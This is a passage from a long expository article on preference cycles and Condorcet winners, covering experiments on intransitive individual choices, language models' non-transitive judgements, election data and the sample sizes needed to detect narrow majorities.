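The assumption of independent clocks is harder to drop. It implies that a judge who unexpectedly likes one response is no more likely to like a similar one. This is doubtful. In Sauermann's example of friends choosing a holiday rental, someone who likes beaches will tend to rank all the beach houses highly. Such patterns can raise or lower the chance of a winner. If the friends differ only in how far from the sea they want to stay, and each prefers houses closer to their own ideal distance, their preferences are single-peaked. An odd number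 of friends will then have a Condorcet winner even among a million houses, as long as no two houses are equally far from the sea. But if three friends' rankings of n houses are rotations of one another, the probability of a winner is only about 3/n. So for the same number of judges and the same long list of options, the chance of a winner can be 1 or close to 0, depending on how the judges' rankings are related.

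## Do individual judges contradict themselves, or is it noise?

The last two sections covered groups of judges who each have a consistent ranking. But a single judge can also choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. If those choices reflect the judge's real preferences, there is no Condorcet winner even for a group of one. But if the judge misread a question or pressed the wrong button, there may still be a Condorcet winner. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about which explanation is right.

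### How many cycles noise produces

A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model exactly can still give cyclic answers by chance. If the strengths of a, b and c are 4, 2 and 1, and the judge answers each of the three pairwise questions once, the answers will be cyclic about 18% of the time, although a is the Condorcet winner. If a judge tosses a coin for every answer, the answers will be cyclic 25% of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible sets of answers are cyclic. So finding cycles in 20% of the sets of answers in an experiment is not, by itself, evidence that anyone has cyclic preferences.

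A rate above 25% doesn't settle the matter either, because the ceiling depends on the kind of noise:

| The judge's behaviour | Highest possible rate of cycles |
|---|---|
| Pairwise probabilities are moderately transitive, as in BTL | 25% |
| The judge draws a new consistent ranking for each question | 33% |
| The judge has one ranking and makes errors at any rates below one half | just under 50% |

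The academic who meets her student at whichever place is nearest reaches the 33%. Each of her three majorities is 2/3, so her answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27, for a total of 1/3. To approach 50%, a judge must almost never make a mistake about a and b or about b and c, but choose between a and c almost at random.

Some researchers instead compare how often cycles occur in each direction. Under the BTL model both directions are equally common, so a large excess of one suggests a real cyclic preference, though it can also arise because some questions are harder than others. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a judge who always prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, but who makes errors 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. This judge chooses a over b,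 b over c and c over a 24% of the time, and gives the reverse cycle less than 1% of the time.

Asking each question many times and taking the judge's majority answer removes most of the noise if the preferences are clear, but doesn't help if they are evenly balanced. A judge who answers by tossing a coin has cyclic majorities among three options 25% of the time, whether the experimenter asks each question 3 times or 301.

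### What could cause a genuine cycle

The best-known explanation is that people ignore small differences until they add up. The Israeli psychologist Amos Tversky designed five lotteries in 1969 to test this. Regenwetter and colleagues later used the same lotteries with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
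| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

Someone who thinks a difference of 1/24 in the chances is too small to matter will choose by the prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the chances of a and e differ by 4/24. If that is too much to ignore, the same person chooses e over a, so no lottery beats all the others.

People may also choose whatever wins most often. Suppose someone draws a marble from an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue marbles, and its colour determines what each of three lotteries pays:

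| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27 | 5 | 5 |

X pays more than Y for two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z for two, and Z pays more than X for two. This is a version of the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, described in 1959, which also explains the three dice in the section on the BTL model. Preferring the option that wins more often can be sensible. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives the example of a broker who is rewarded only if the chosen portfolio beats the alternatives.

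Regret can produce a cycle in the opposite direction. In economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 theory, people give extra weight to outcomes in which the rejected option would have paid much more. Someone who held X would regret a blue marble, which pays 3 when Y would have paid 10, so they choose Y over X. Someone who held Y would regret a red marble, which pays 10 when Z would have paid 27, so they choose Z over Y. Someone who held Z would regret a white marble, which pays 5 when X would have paid 15, and they may choose X over Z if that loss matters more to them than the difference between 15 and 27.

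One formula, which Birnbaum uses, covers both of these mechanisms. For each colour, we take the gap between the values of the two prizes and raise its size to a power β. We count the result as positive if it favours the first lottery and negative if it favours the second, and then add up the three colours. The person chooses the first lottery if the total is positive. If a prize of x has a value of x^0.4, so that extra money matters less when the prize is already large, the totals are:

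| β | X against Y | Y against Z | Z against X | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.08 | Z over Y, Y over X, Z over X |
| 1.3 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.08 | Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z |

When β is 1, each total is the difference between the summed values of two lotteries. The exact totals in that row add up to zero, so they can't all have the same sign, and the choices must be consistent. When β is below 1, large gaps count for less and the number of winning colours matters more. When β is above 1, large gaps dominate, as in regret theory. Someone whose β moves from 0.7 to 1.3 would therefore go from one cycle to the reverse cycle, with a consistent ranking in between.

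The formula can't fully explain people's choices, because it ignores any colour for which both lotteries pay the same. Birnbaum and a colleague found in 1995 that people preferred a lottery paying 2, 40 or 44 to one paying 2, 10 or 98, but that the preference reversed when the shared prize was 108 instead of 2.

### Tversky's experiment and its critics

In an early experiment on cyclic preferences, Kenneth May (1954) had participants choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, point out that May found a cycle in the participants' combined choices, which a group can produce even if each person's ranking is consistent. They credit Tversky with the first evidence about individuals.

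Tversky's participants compared each of the ten pairs of lotteries 20 times, with other questions in between to stop them remembering earlier answers. Almost all of them broke weak transitivity at least once. But Tversky had screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are.

With only twenty answers per pair, chance can also easily make a preference appear reversed. Someone who prefers a to c 55% of the time will choose c more often than a in about a quarter of such experiments. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a test suited to this kind of hypothesis and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

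Regenwetter and colleagues also object that even significant violations of weak transitivity don't prove that a person's rankings are inconsistent. Someone whose ranking changes from one question to the next, like the academic, can break weak transitivity despite having a consistent ranking at every moment. The researchers therefore test the triangle inequality, which no mixture of consistent rankings can break. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke it in their raw figures, but only one did so by more than chance could explain.

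They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students answered each question 20 times for three sets of five lotteries: Tversky's, a set in which all the lotteries had the same average payout, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting datasets, one for each student and set of lotteries, 23 satisfied every triangle inequality exactly, and only two, both from the same student, broke the inequalities significantly. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected 76.6% of datasets simulated from randomly chosen probabilities that break the inequalities.

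The results also show that counting cycles is misleading. Each of the 54 sets of results contained 200 groups of three answers that could have been cyclic, so answering by coin toss would have produced about 50 cycles per set. The counts ranged from 0 to 55. The two sets that significantly violated the triangle inequality had 29 and 46 cycles, but 12 of the other sets had more than 29, and six of those 12 satisfied the inequality exactly.

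### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna suspected that earlier experiments had found few cycles because they used the wrong lotteries. They designed ten sets of three lotteries based on the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, including X, Y and Z above, and added an eleventh set as a control. One hundred students at the University of Warwick compared every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and the experimenters paid each student according to one randomly chosen answer.

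Across the ten sets, 27.1% of the answers were cyclic the first time and 25.8% the second time, compared with 6% in the control. The ten-set averages are close to what coin-tossing would produce, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The rates for X, Y and Z were 59% and 60%. Butler and Pogrebna say random errors can't push the rate above 25%, but this is true only if the pairwise probabilities are at least moderately transitive. Both rates are also above 50%, the limit for a fixed ranking with any error rates below one half.

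The repeated answers are stronger evidence. Students had 1,000 opportunities to give the same three answers twice, and did so 366 times. In 117 of those cases (32%), the answers were cyclic. If everyone had tossed coins, we would expect about 125 repeats, 31 of them cyclic. The students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others. If carelessness were the main cause of cycles, we would expect the more consistent students to have fewer.

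The theory behind the lotteries predicts that people prefer the more frequent winner, and so choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but the reverse cycle was almost three times as common. The reverse cycle is also the one in the bottom row of the table above, where large gaps dominate. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that it was more common because their average payouts follow the same order as in older experiments that produced it.

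The group's combined choices for this set were cyclic too: 71.5% preferred Y to X, 64.5% preferred Z to Y, and 73% preferred X to Z. As proportions, these add up to 2.09, above the limit of 2 for any mixture of consistent rankings. With only 100 students, the excess could be due to chance.

The students also ranked all three lotteries together, which provides another test. Anyone who ranks Y first also ranks it above Z, so if shifting but consistent rankings explained the results, the share who put Y first could not exceed the share who chose Y over Z. But 48.5% put Y first, and only 35.5% chose it over Z. This difference may mean that people's pairwise preferences are cyclic, or that seeing X changes how they compare Y with Z.

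### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum argues that neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality can show whether a person's preferences are cyclic. The judge with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% breaks the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, but never has a cyclic preference. A judge can also satisfy both conditions while having cyclic preferences two-thirds of the time. Suppose that a third of the time a judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, another third of the time has exactly the reverse preferences, and otherwise ranks the options a, b, c. Then p(a,b) and p(b,c) are 2/3 and p(c,a) is 1/3, so both conditions hold.

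Birnbaum's alternative, the *true-and-error model*, uses answers to the same question asked twice within a short session. The model assumes that the person's preferences don't change during the session, so any change in the answer must be an error. If the error rate is e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if someone changes 18% of their answers, the error rate is 10%.

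With three pairs there are eight possible patterns of preference, two of them cyclic. The person answers every question twice, so there are 64 possible patterns of answers. Birnbaum estimates the three error rates and how often the person has each of the eight preference patterns, then tests whether excluding the two cyclic patterns makes the fit significantly worse. Most of the information comes from repeated cycles. Someone with a consistent ranking who makes errors 10% of the time on every pair gives cyclic answers in 9% of cases, but gives the same cycle both times in less than 1%.

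Birnbaum gave 24 students the four sets of lotteries that had produced the most cycles in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment. Each student compared every pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. The same marble determined the prize in both lotteries. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random.

For 20 of the remaining 22 students, the most common pattern was a consistent ranking. Seven students had cyclic preferences significantly often. Three favoured the more frequent winner, in an estimated 34% to 95% of cases, and the other four had the reverse cycle, in an estimated 8% to 33%. Only one student chose the more frequent winner in all four sets throughout the experiment. Birnbaum estimates 14% of the preference patterns were cyclic, compared with 44% for the same four sets in Butler and Pogrebna's data, so the rate depends heavily on the people or on details of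 the experiment.

Averages hid one student's cyclic preferences. For the first 21 sessions, this student's answers varied but were mostly consistent with a ranking. They then changed, and in the last eight sessions the student gave the same cycle for all four sets of lotteries without exception. The student's overall choice proportions still satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets and weak transitivity in three. Noise cannot easily explain eight sessions of identical answers, but the student may have adopted a shortcut, such as counting winning colours, after answering hundreds of similar questions. Birnbaum accepts that the experiment's design may have created some of the cyclic preferences observed.

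The experiment also undermines an assumption behind the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, which treats a person's answers as independent draws from a fixed mixture of rankings. Birnbaum found that a student's answers were more alike when the sessions were closer together, significantly so for 15 of the 22 students, so preferences seem to drift. The true-and-error model allows preferences to change between sessions but counts any change within a session as an error. It also fitted three of the students poorly, including the one who switched to a cycle.

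### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the time people take to answer. People usually decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. They also make more errors when they are nearly indifferent, so errors tend to be slow. The method works as follows:

1. Each time a judge compares x and y, the judge feels some strength of preference, positive for x or negative for y, and chooses accordingly. This feeling varies from one occasion to the next. The judge's underlying preference is its average.
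2. The stronger the feeling in either direction, the faster the judge answers.
3. For every time limit t, we count how often the judge chose x within that time and how often the judge chose y. If x is never behind at any time limit, and is ahead at some, the method certifies that the judge prefers x to y.
4. If the method certifies every preference around a cycle, the cycle is genuine.

In symbols, the condition in step 3 is

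p(x,y) × G(t) ≥ p(y,x) × H(t) at every t

where G(t) is the share of the choices of x that took no longer than t, and H(t) is the same share for the choices of y.

Suppose a judge chooses x 12 times and y 8 times. If x leads 4 to 2 after one second and 9 to 5 after two, and is never behind, the method certifies that the judge prefers x. If the three fastest answers were all for y, the method doesn't certify this, even though the final count is still 12 to 8.

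The count works because fast answers reflect strong feelings. If x is not behind y at any time limit, then feelings for x above any given strength are at least as common as feelings for y above that strength. The average feeling therefore favours x or is neutral, whatever the shape of the noise.

A judge can choose y more often than x and still prefer x on average. Suppose the judge slightly prefers y (strength 1) on 60% of occasions and strongly prefers x (strength 4) on the other 40%. The average preference is then −0.6 + 1.6 = 1 in favour of x. The response-time method won't show a preference for y in this case, because the judge chooses x quickly.

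The method also accounts for shifting rankings. If the judge values each option on a single scale at any given moment, the differences in value between a and b, b and c, and c and a add up to zero. If the judge's values shift in the same way for all three questions, the average differences also add up to zero. They can't all be positive, so at least one preference in the cycle should fail the test.

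Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments on lotteries. Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues ran the first, published in 2015. Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues ran the second with participants in a brain scanner and published it in 2010. The figures in the last three rows are averages across participants.

| | 2015 experiment | 2010 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
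| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Pairs with a certified preference | 56.7% | 77.0% |
| Possible cycles in which weak transitivity failed | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of those failures certified as genuine | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The method therefore certifies roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The remaining failures may be noise or genuine cycles that the method can't confirm. Apart from exact ties, every certified cycle is also a failure, because the condition in step 3 can't hold for an option the judge chose less than half the time.

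Two participants in the 2010 experiment show the difference. One chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of cases, the $475 lottery over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 lottery over the $500 one in 60%. The first two preferences passed the test but the third didn't, so this cycle may be noise. The other participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, the $425 lottery to a 35% chance of $450, and the $450 lottery to the $400 one. The majorities in this cycle were 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three preferences passed the test.

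The second participant's cycle is typical of the certified ones. People repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then choose the original gamble over the one they ended up with. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one Tversky had in mind, but the same mechanism could explain it if people ignore small differences in the prize instead of small differences in the odds.

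The evidence that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call conclusive rules out a very wide range of noise, but only if people answer faster when their preferences are stronger. Suppose someone answers quickly when thinking about the odds and slowly when thinking about the prize, even though their preferences are equally strong in both cases. The fast answers would then carry too much weight, and the method could indicate a preference that the average doesn't support.

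The method also treats the measured response times as exact, although the 2010 experiment had only 20 answers per pair. If someone tossed a coin for all 20 answers, and their speed had nothing to do with their choice, one option would never be behind in about 35% of pairs. All three preferences in a cycle would pass about one time in twenty. These figures ignore the smoothing that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply to the data. Chance may account for some of the certified cycles, but coin-tossing alone would produce a rate well below the 39.6% in the table.

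Other analyses of the same 30 people suggest that some of them, but not all, have cyclic preferences. In one analysis, models that allow cycles gave the best description of 7 participants. In another, such a model fitted 14 of the 30 well.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to decide which of two responses is better. We can easily ask the model the same question many times, so we can estimate its pairwise probabilities more precisely than a person's. But its answers can depend on the wording of the prompt, the labels and the order of the options, and any of these could create a cycle.

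Many rankings of language models come from comparing each model's responses with those of a single baseline model. Xu and colleagues showed in 2025 that language-model judges can have non-transitive preferences, so the ranking depends on which baseline the evaluator picks. With a cyclic judge, model A's responses can beat a baseline that model B's lose to, then lose to a second baseline that B's beat, which is impossible with a transitive judge.

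In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single score per option plus random noise could explain language models' pairwise judgements. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 options each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of the options.

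With 50 options there are 19,600 sets of three, so noise alone would produce many apparent violations. Chawla and colleagues therefore measured how far the pairwise probabilities fell short of strong transitivity on average, and compared this with simulated data in which the probability depended only on the gap between two options' Borda scores. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained significant when they looked at one prompt and one order at a time, so differences between prompts or orders can't explain it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

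Their explanation is that each of a language model's answers comes from one of several consistent rankings, which the model may have because it learned from many people with different values. A mixture of BTL models often predicted held-out answers better than a single BTL model did. The number of rankings varied between tasks. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B needed about three for the sizes of cities. Cities have only one correct order by size, so the extra rankings there are more likely to be patterns of error than different values.

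The test rejects the hypothesis that each option has a single score with the same kind of noise. It doesn't show that the models' preferences are cyclic. The 21-judge vote also breaks strong transitivity, yet it has a Condorcet winner. Even the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's answers involves only three of the 50 people in the task, and one of the other 47 may still beat everyone else.

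## How often do real groups have a Condorcet winner?

Large public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, but small polls often don't. The best evidence comes from elections in which voters rank the candidates, because a ranked ballot shows which candidate the voter prefers in every pair it covers. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) looked for Condorcet winners in three collections of such elections and in polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked votes.

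| | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| US elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The poll averages cover only the polls that had a Condorcet winner. The US elections run from 1998 to 2024 and include 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association. Most of the Scottish elections filled several council seats at once, but the ballots still show whether one candidate beats all the others. Across the three sets of elections, 16 of 1,936 (less than 1%) had no Condorcet winner. At the US rate, we would expect only about one exception in 328 elections, so Australia's perfect record doesn't show that its voters are unusual.

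Some of these elections were bound to have a Condorcet winner, because a candidate whom most voters rank first beats everyone else. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. It cites an earlier study of 147 of these elections, which found only one without a Condorcet winner, so first-place majorities don't explain the high rate.

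Most countries don't use ranked ballots, but surveys can be used to estimate voters' rankings. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the study converted each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when the respondents were weighted to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles were also rare lower in the rankings, with only five among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

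### The two US exceptions

The first US election without a winner was for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council in 2021, with about 10,000 voters and five candidates. Yusra Arab, a Democrat, Cam Gordon, the Green incumbent, and Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist, each beat the other two candidates by more than 2,000 votes, but formed a cycle among themselves. The second was for a seat on the Oakland school board in 2022, where the only three candidates formed a cycle. Todd and Volić give these margins:

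| Election | Winner of the pair | Loser of the pair | Margin (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Arab | Gordon | 225 |
| Minneapolis | Gordon | Worlobah | 73 |
| Minneapolis | Worlobah | Arab | 15 |
| Oakland | Resnick | Manigo | 557 |
| Oakland | Hutchinson | Resnick | 299 |
| Oakland | Manigo | Hutchinson | 46 |

Each cycle depends on one very close contest. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, 24 similar reversals would have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner.

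The Oakland cycle may depend on how officials process unusual ballots. Both cities use instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. The county first announced that Resnick had won, then corrected a counting error and declared Hutchinson the winner by 256 votes in the final round. The table gives a margin of 299 votes between the same two candidates. The 43-vote difference is almost as large as Manigo's 46-vote lead over Hutchinson, which completes the cycle.

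One of the Scottish cycles, in a 2022 Aberdeenshire election with eight candidates, was even closer. Each of the three candidates in the top cycle lost one head-to-head contest, by 9, 14 and 70 votes.

### Telling ties from cycles

A group can also lack a Condorcet winner because its best options tie. Neither US exception involves a tie at the top. Todd and Volić mark two of the 14 Scottish exceptions as ties, and the other 12 appear to be cycles. Todd and Volić don't separate ties from cycles in the 5,884 polls without a winner, so the 26% of polls that lack one may include ties as well as cycles. Ties are common in groups as small as those polled. If 32 voters are each equally likely to prefer either of two options, they split exactly in half 14% of the time, compared with about 1% for 5,000 voters and 0.3% for 70,000.

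Boehmer and Schaar (2023) separate the two in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. Most of their "voters" aren't people. In one dataset each voter is a weekly tennis ranking, in another a stage of the Tour de France, and in another an indicator of quality of life in different cities. They drew 500 samples from each dataset, each with 15 options and 30 voters.

| | All datasets | City rankings |
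|---|---|---|
| One option beats all others | 86% | 37% |
| No such option, but at least one is unbeaten | 8% | 28% |
| Every option loses to another | 6% | 35% |

Only the last row requires a cycle, so ties account for more than half of the missing winners overall and almost half in the city rankings. The even number of voters makes ties more likely. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that with an even number of voters, even single-peaked preferences guarantee only an unbeaten option rather than a Condorcet winner.

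The city figure comes from a single table of 12 indicators for 216 cities, from which Boehmer and Schaar drew all 500 samples. Its low rate of winners is unsurprising, since rankings by criteria that measure different things can produce majority cycles, just as people's rankings can. In the datasets where voters nearly agree, such as a country's daily music charts within one month, about 96% of samples had a strict winner.

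Studies of elections also differ in what they count. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found an unbeaten party in every one but a strict winner in only a small minority. Exact ties would be rare in national surveys, so the two studies probably apply different standards for a win. Both suggest that cycles at the top are very rare.

### Why the rates differ

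Besides ties, small groups can have cycles that the wider population doesn't have, because chance can easily reverse a narrow majority when there are only 33 voters.

Each extra option is another rival that may beat or tie with the favourite. If voters in a large group ranked the options at random, the group would have a Condorcet winner 58% of the time with eight options and 51% with ten, so the 73.6% for internet polls is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In Todd and Volić's data, the polls have both the most options and the fewest voters, so we can't tell from comparing them with elections how much each factor contributes.

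Incomplete ballots are a third complication, because enough preferences may be missing to change a result. Graham-Squire and McCune treat the candidates a voter leaves out as tied for last. In Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, about 30% of voters ranked only one of the three main candidates. On the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune list, Nick Begich, a Republican, beat the Democrat Mary Peltola by 87,888 votes to 79,446. Another 21,237 voters ranked only Sarah Palin, also a Republican, and so expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. Begich also beat Palin, which made him the Condorcet winner, although only 47% of all voters had ranked him above Peltola.

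If 70% of the voters who ranked only Palin had preferred Peltola to Begich, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner on complete ballots. This is unlikely, since 90% of the Palin voters who named a second choice chose Begich. But the 15-vote margin in Minneapolis, where voters may rank only three candidates, could easily have been reversed on complete ballots. To see how much missing rankings matter, McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, analyse real ballots both as cast and after filling in the missing ranks by a proportional rule.

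Size alone doesn't explain why elections almost never have cycles, because even very large groups often lack a Condorcet winner if their rankings are random. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, only 264 (55%) of the 480 elections generated by computer from several statistical models had a Condorcet winner. Real voters' rankings must therefore share some structure that many of these models lack.

If a single dimension orders voters' preferences, it is most likely the left–right political spectrum. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reports that voters in partisan elections largely line up along it. Barbaro and Kurella tested this by predicting each respondent's rating of a party from the distance between the respondent and the party on a left–right scale. Distance alone explained about half of the variation in ratings, which is a strong relationship but leaves room for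 other disagreements. In 83% of the elections, they needed two or three dimensions to describe the ratings adequately.

Boehmer and Schaar cite an analysis of two sets of more than 10,000 rankings from the 2002 Irish general election, in which more than 95% of voters would have to be removed to make the rest single-peaked. Strict single-peakedness therefore does not explain why cycles are rare, but a looser pattern is enough to prevent most of them. If voters rank the middle party last less often than the parties on either side, the majority preferences will usually be transitive.

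In a sample of 938 respondents from the 2017 Dutch election, the centre-left party D66 was the Condorcet winner despite small margins. It led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 and also narrowly led the left-wing GroenLinks. The VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both of the VVD's results were reversed, the three parties would form a cycle. Sampling error could easily reverse either one, but Barbaro and Kurella still found a Condorcet winner among the Dutch parties when they resampled the respondents.

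The reason is that the two reversals rarely occur together. A sample with more left-wing respondents helps GroenLinks against the VVD, but it also helps D66 against the VVD. Only voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last contribute to both reversals, and they made up about 5% of the sample. (Barbaro and Kurella illustrate this by asking whether 16 new respondents would all hold that ranking. This understates the role of chance, because resampling redraws all 938 people, but the conclusion survives.)

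The two US exceptions fit this explanation, though two cases are too few to test it. All three leading candidates in Minneapolis were on the left, so the left–right scale may not have separated them clearly. The Oakland school board election was nonpartisan.

### Human judgements of language models' responses

It is harder to say how often people's judgements of language models' responses have a Condorcet winner. To find out, researchers need at least three responses to the same prompt and many people's judgements of every pair. The simplest way to get these is to have each person rank all the responses, since one ranking covers every pair. But a ranking can't show whether that person's own pairwise choices would form a cycle.

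Ordinary preference datasets rarely meet these requirements. Many contain only two responses to each prompt, compared by one or two people. A cycle requires at least three responses, so even a million such comparisons would not show how often cycles occur.

Some datasets have more responses per prompt but rule out cycles by construction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human preferences between answers to 300,000 questions. Nearly all come from an older dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, which records a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Because each comment has a single score, these preferences can never form a cycle, whatever the voters think.

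Jahan and colleagues looked for cycles in the judgements of three older language models and found them in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures measure each model's own consistency, not whether a group of people would agree on a winner.

How often a group has a Condorcet winner also depends on which responses people compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (the Community Alignment paper) argues that the responses in existing datasets are too similar to reveal the main ways in which people's values differ. If every response takes the same position on a moral question, people can't show that they disagree about it by choosing between them. The paper therefore introduces a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, with responses deliberately made more varied. Greater variety could reveal cycles that similar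 responses hide, but it could also produce clearer majorities.

Chawla and colleagues, who found several rankings within individual language models, used two sources of human judgements. One is a collection of 4,030 jokes in which five people judged each pair they were shown. That is more judges per pair than usual, but each joke appears in only 14 pairs, so the collection covers about 0.35% of all possible pairs. Chawla and colleagues gave the language models 50 jokes, and a random selection of that size would include on average only about four of the pairs that people had judged. They report no human rankings for the jokes, and there are too few pairs to tell whether people agree on a funniest one.

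The other source is the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. Chawla and colleagues used dilemmas with one person on each side and 50 types of person, who differed in characteristics such as age and profession, and in some cases in whether they were crossing legally. A mixture of three rankings described the human choices:

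| Share of choices | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 59% | spares children and pregnant women, sacrifices executives and criminals |
| 26% | spares doctors, executives and people crossing legally, at the expense of children and pregnant women |
| 15% | bears no relation to the ranking of Gemma 4 31B, whose choices resemble the first pattern |

If people followed these rankings exactly, there would be no cycles, because the first ranking accounts for more than half of the choices and would decide every majority. But each ranking in the fitted model also includes random variation, so the majorities within the first group may be narrow enough for the other two to overturn. The earlier example of two BTL groups, with shares of 60% and 40%, produced a cycle this way. Chawla and colleagues don't report how many cycles there were in the human choices, so the three rankings show that people disagree but not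 that there is no Condorcet winner.

### How many judgements a test needs

Even with the right kind of data, narrow majorities are hard to measure. If a share p of the population prefers a to b, and n randomly chosen people compare them, the 95% margin of error d is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Rearranging this gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

The table shows the number of judgements, n, at which the margin of error, d, equals the majority's lead over one half. For a majority share of p = 0.51, d is 0.01 and n is about 9,600.

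| True majority | Judgements per pair |
|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 |
| 52% | 2,400 |
| 55% | 380 |
| 60% | 92 |
| 67% | 29 |

These numbers understate how many judgements are needed to detect a majority reliably. With 9,600 judgements, there is only about an even chance of distinguishing a true majority of 51% from a tie, because half of all samples will show less than 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 19,600 judgements.

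To confirm a cycle of three, researchers must establish all three majorities. If each majority is 51%, they need at least 28,800 separate comparisons for a single prompt, or 9,600 people who each rank the same three responses. Comparing all 1,225 pairs of 50 options with this precision would take nearly 12 million separate comparisons.

With only a few judgements per pair, a sample can easily show a cycle that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers a to b, 60% prefers b to c, and 60% prefers a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner. If a different panel of five people judges each pair, each panel has a 32% chance of choosing the less popular option, and the three results form a cycle 22% of the time. With 101 people per panel, the chance of a cycle falls to about 2%.

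Small panels are also bad at detecting a real cycle with narrow margins. If the population's three majorities are 51% and form a cycle, panels of five will produce cyclic results 25.1% of the time, compared with 25% if all three pairs are exactly tied. Such data can neither confirm nor rule out the cycle, and adding more prompts helps only if the researchers assume that the prompts have similar margins.

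## What does a Bradley-Terry fit return when judgements do not follow it?

Fitting a Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model always produces one reward per option, even when no set of rewards could match the judgements. If the comparisons are plentiful and evenly spread across pairs, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda score, which is an option's average pairwise probability against the others. The option with the highest score may not be the Condorcet winner, as in the 21-judge vote.

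Liu and colleagues give an example with five judges. Two rank three responses in the order y1, y2, y3, and the other three rank them y3, y1, y2. Fitting a BTL model to all their preferences gives rewards of 0.31 for y1, −1.24 for y2 and 0 for y3.

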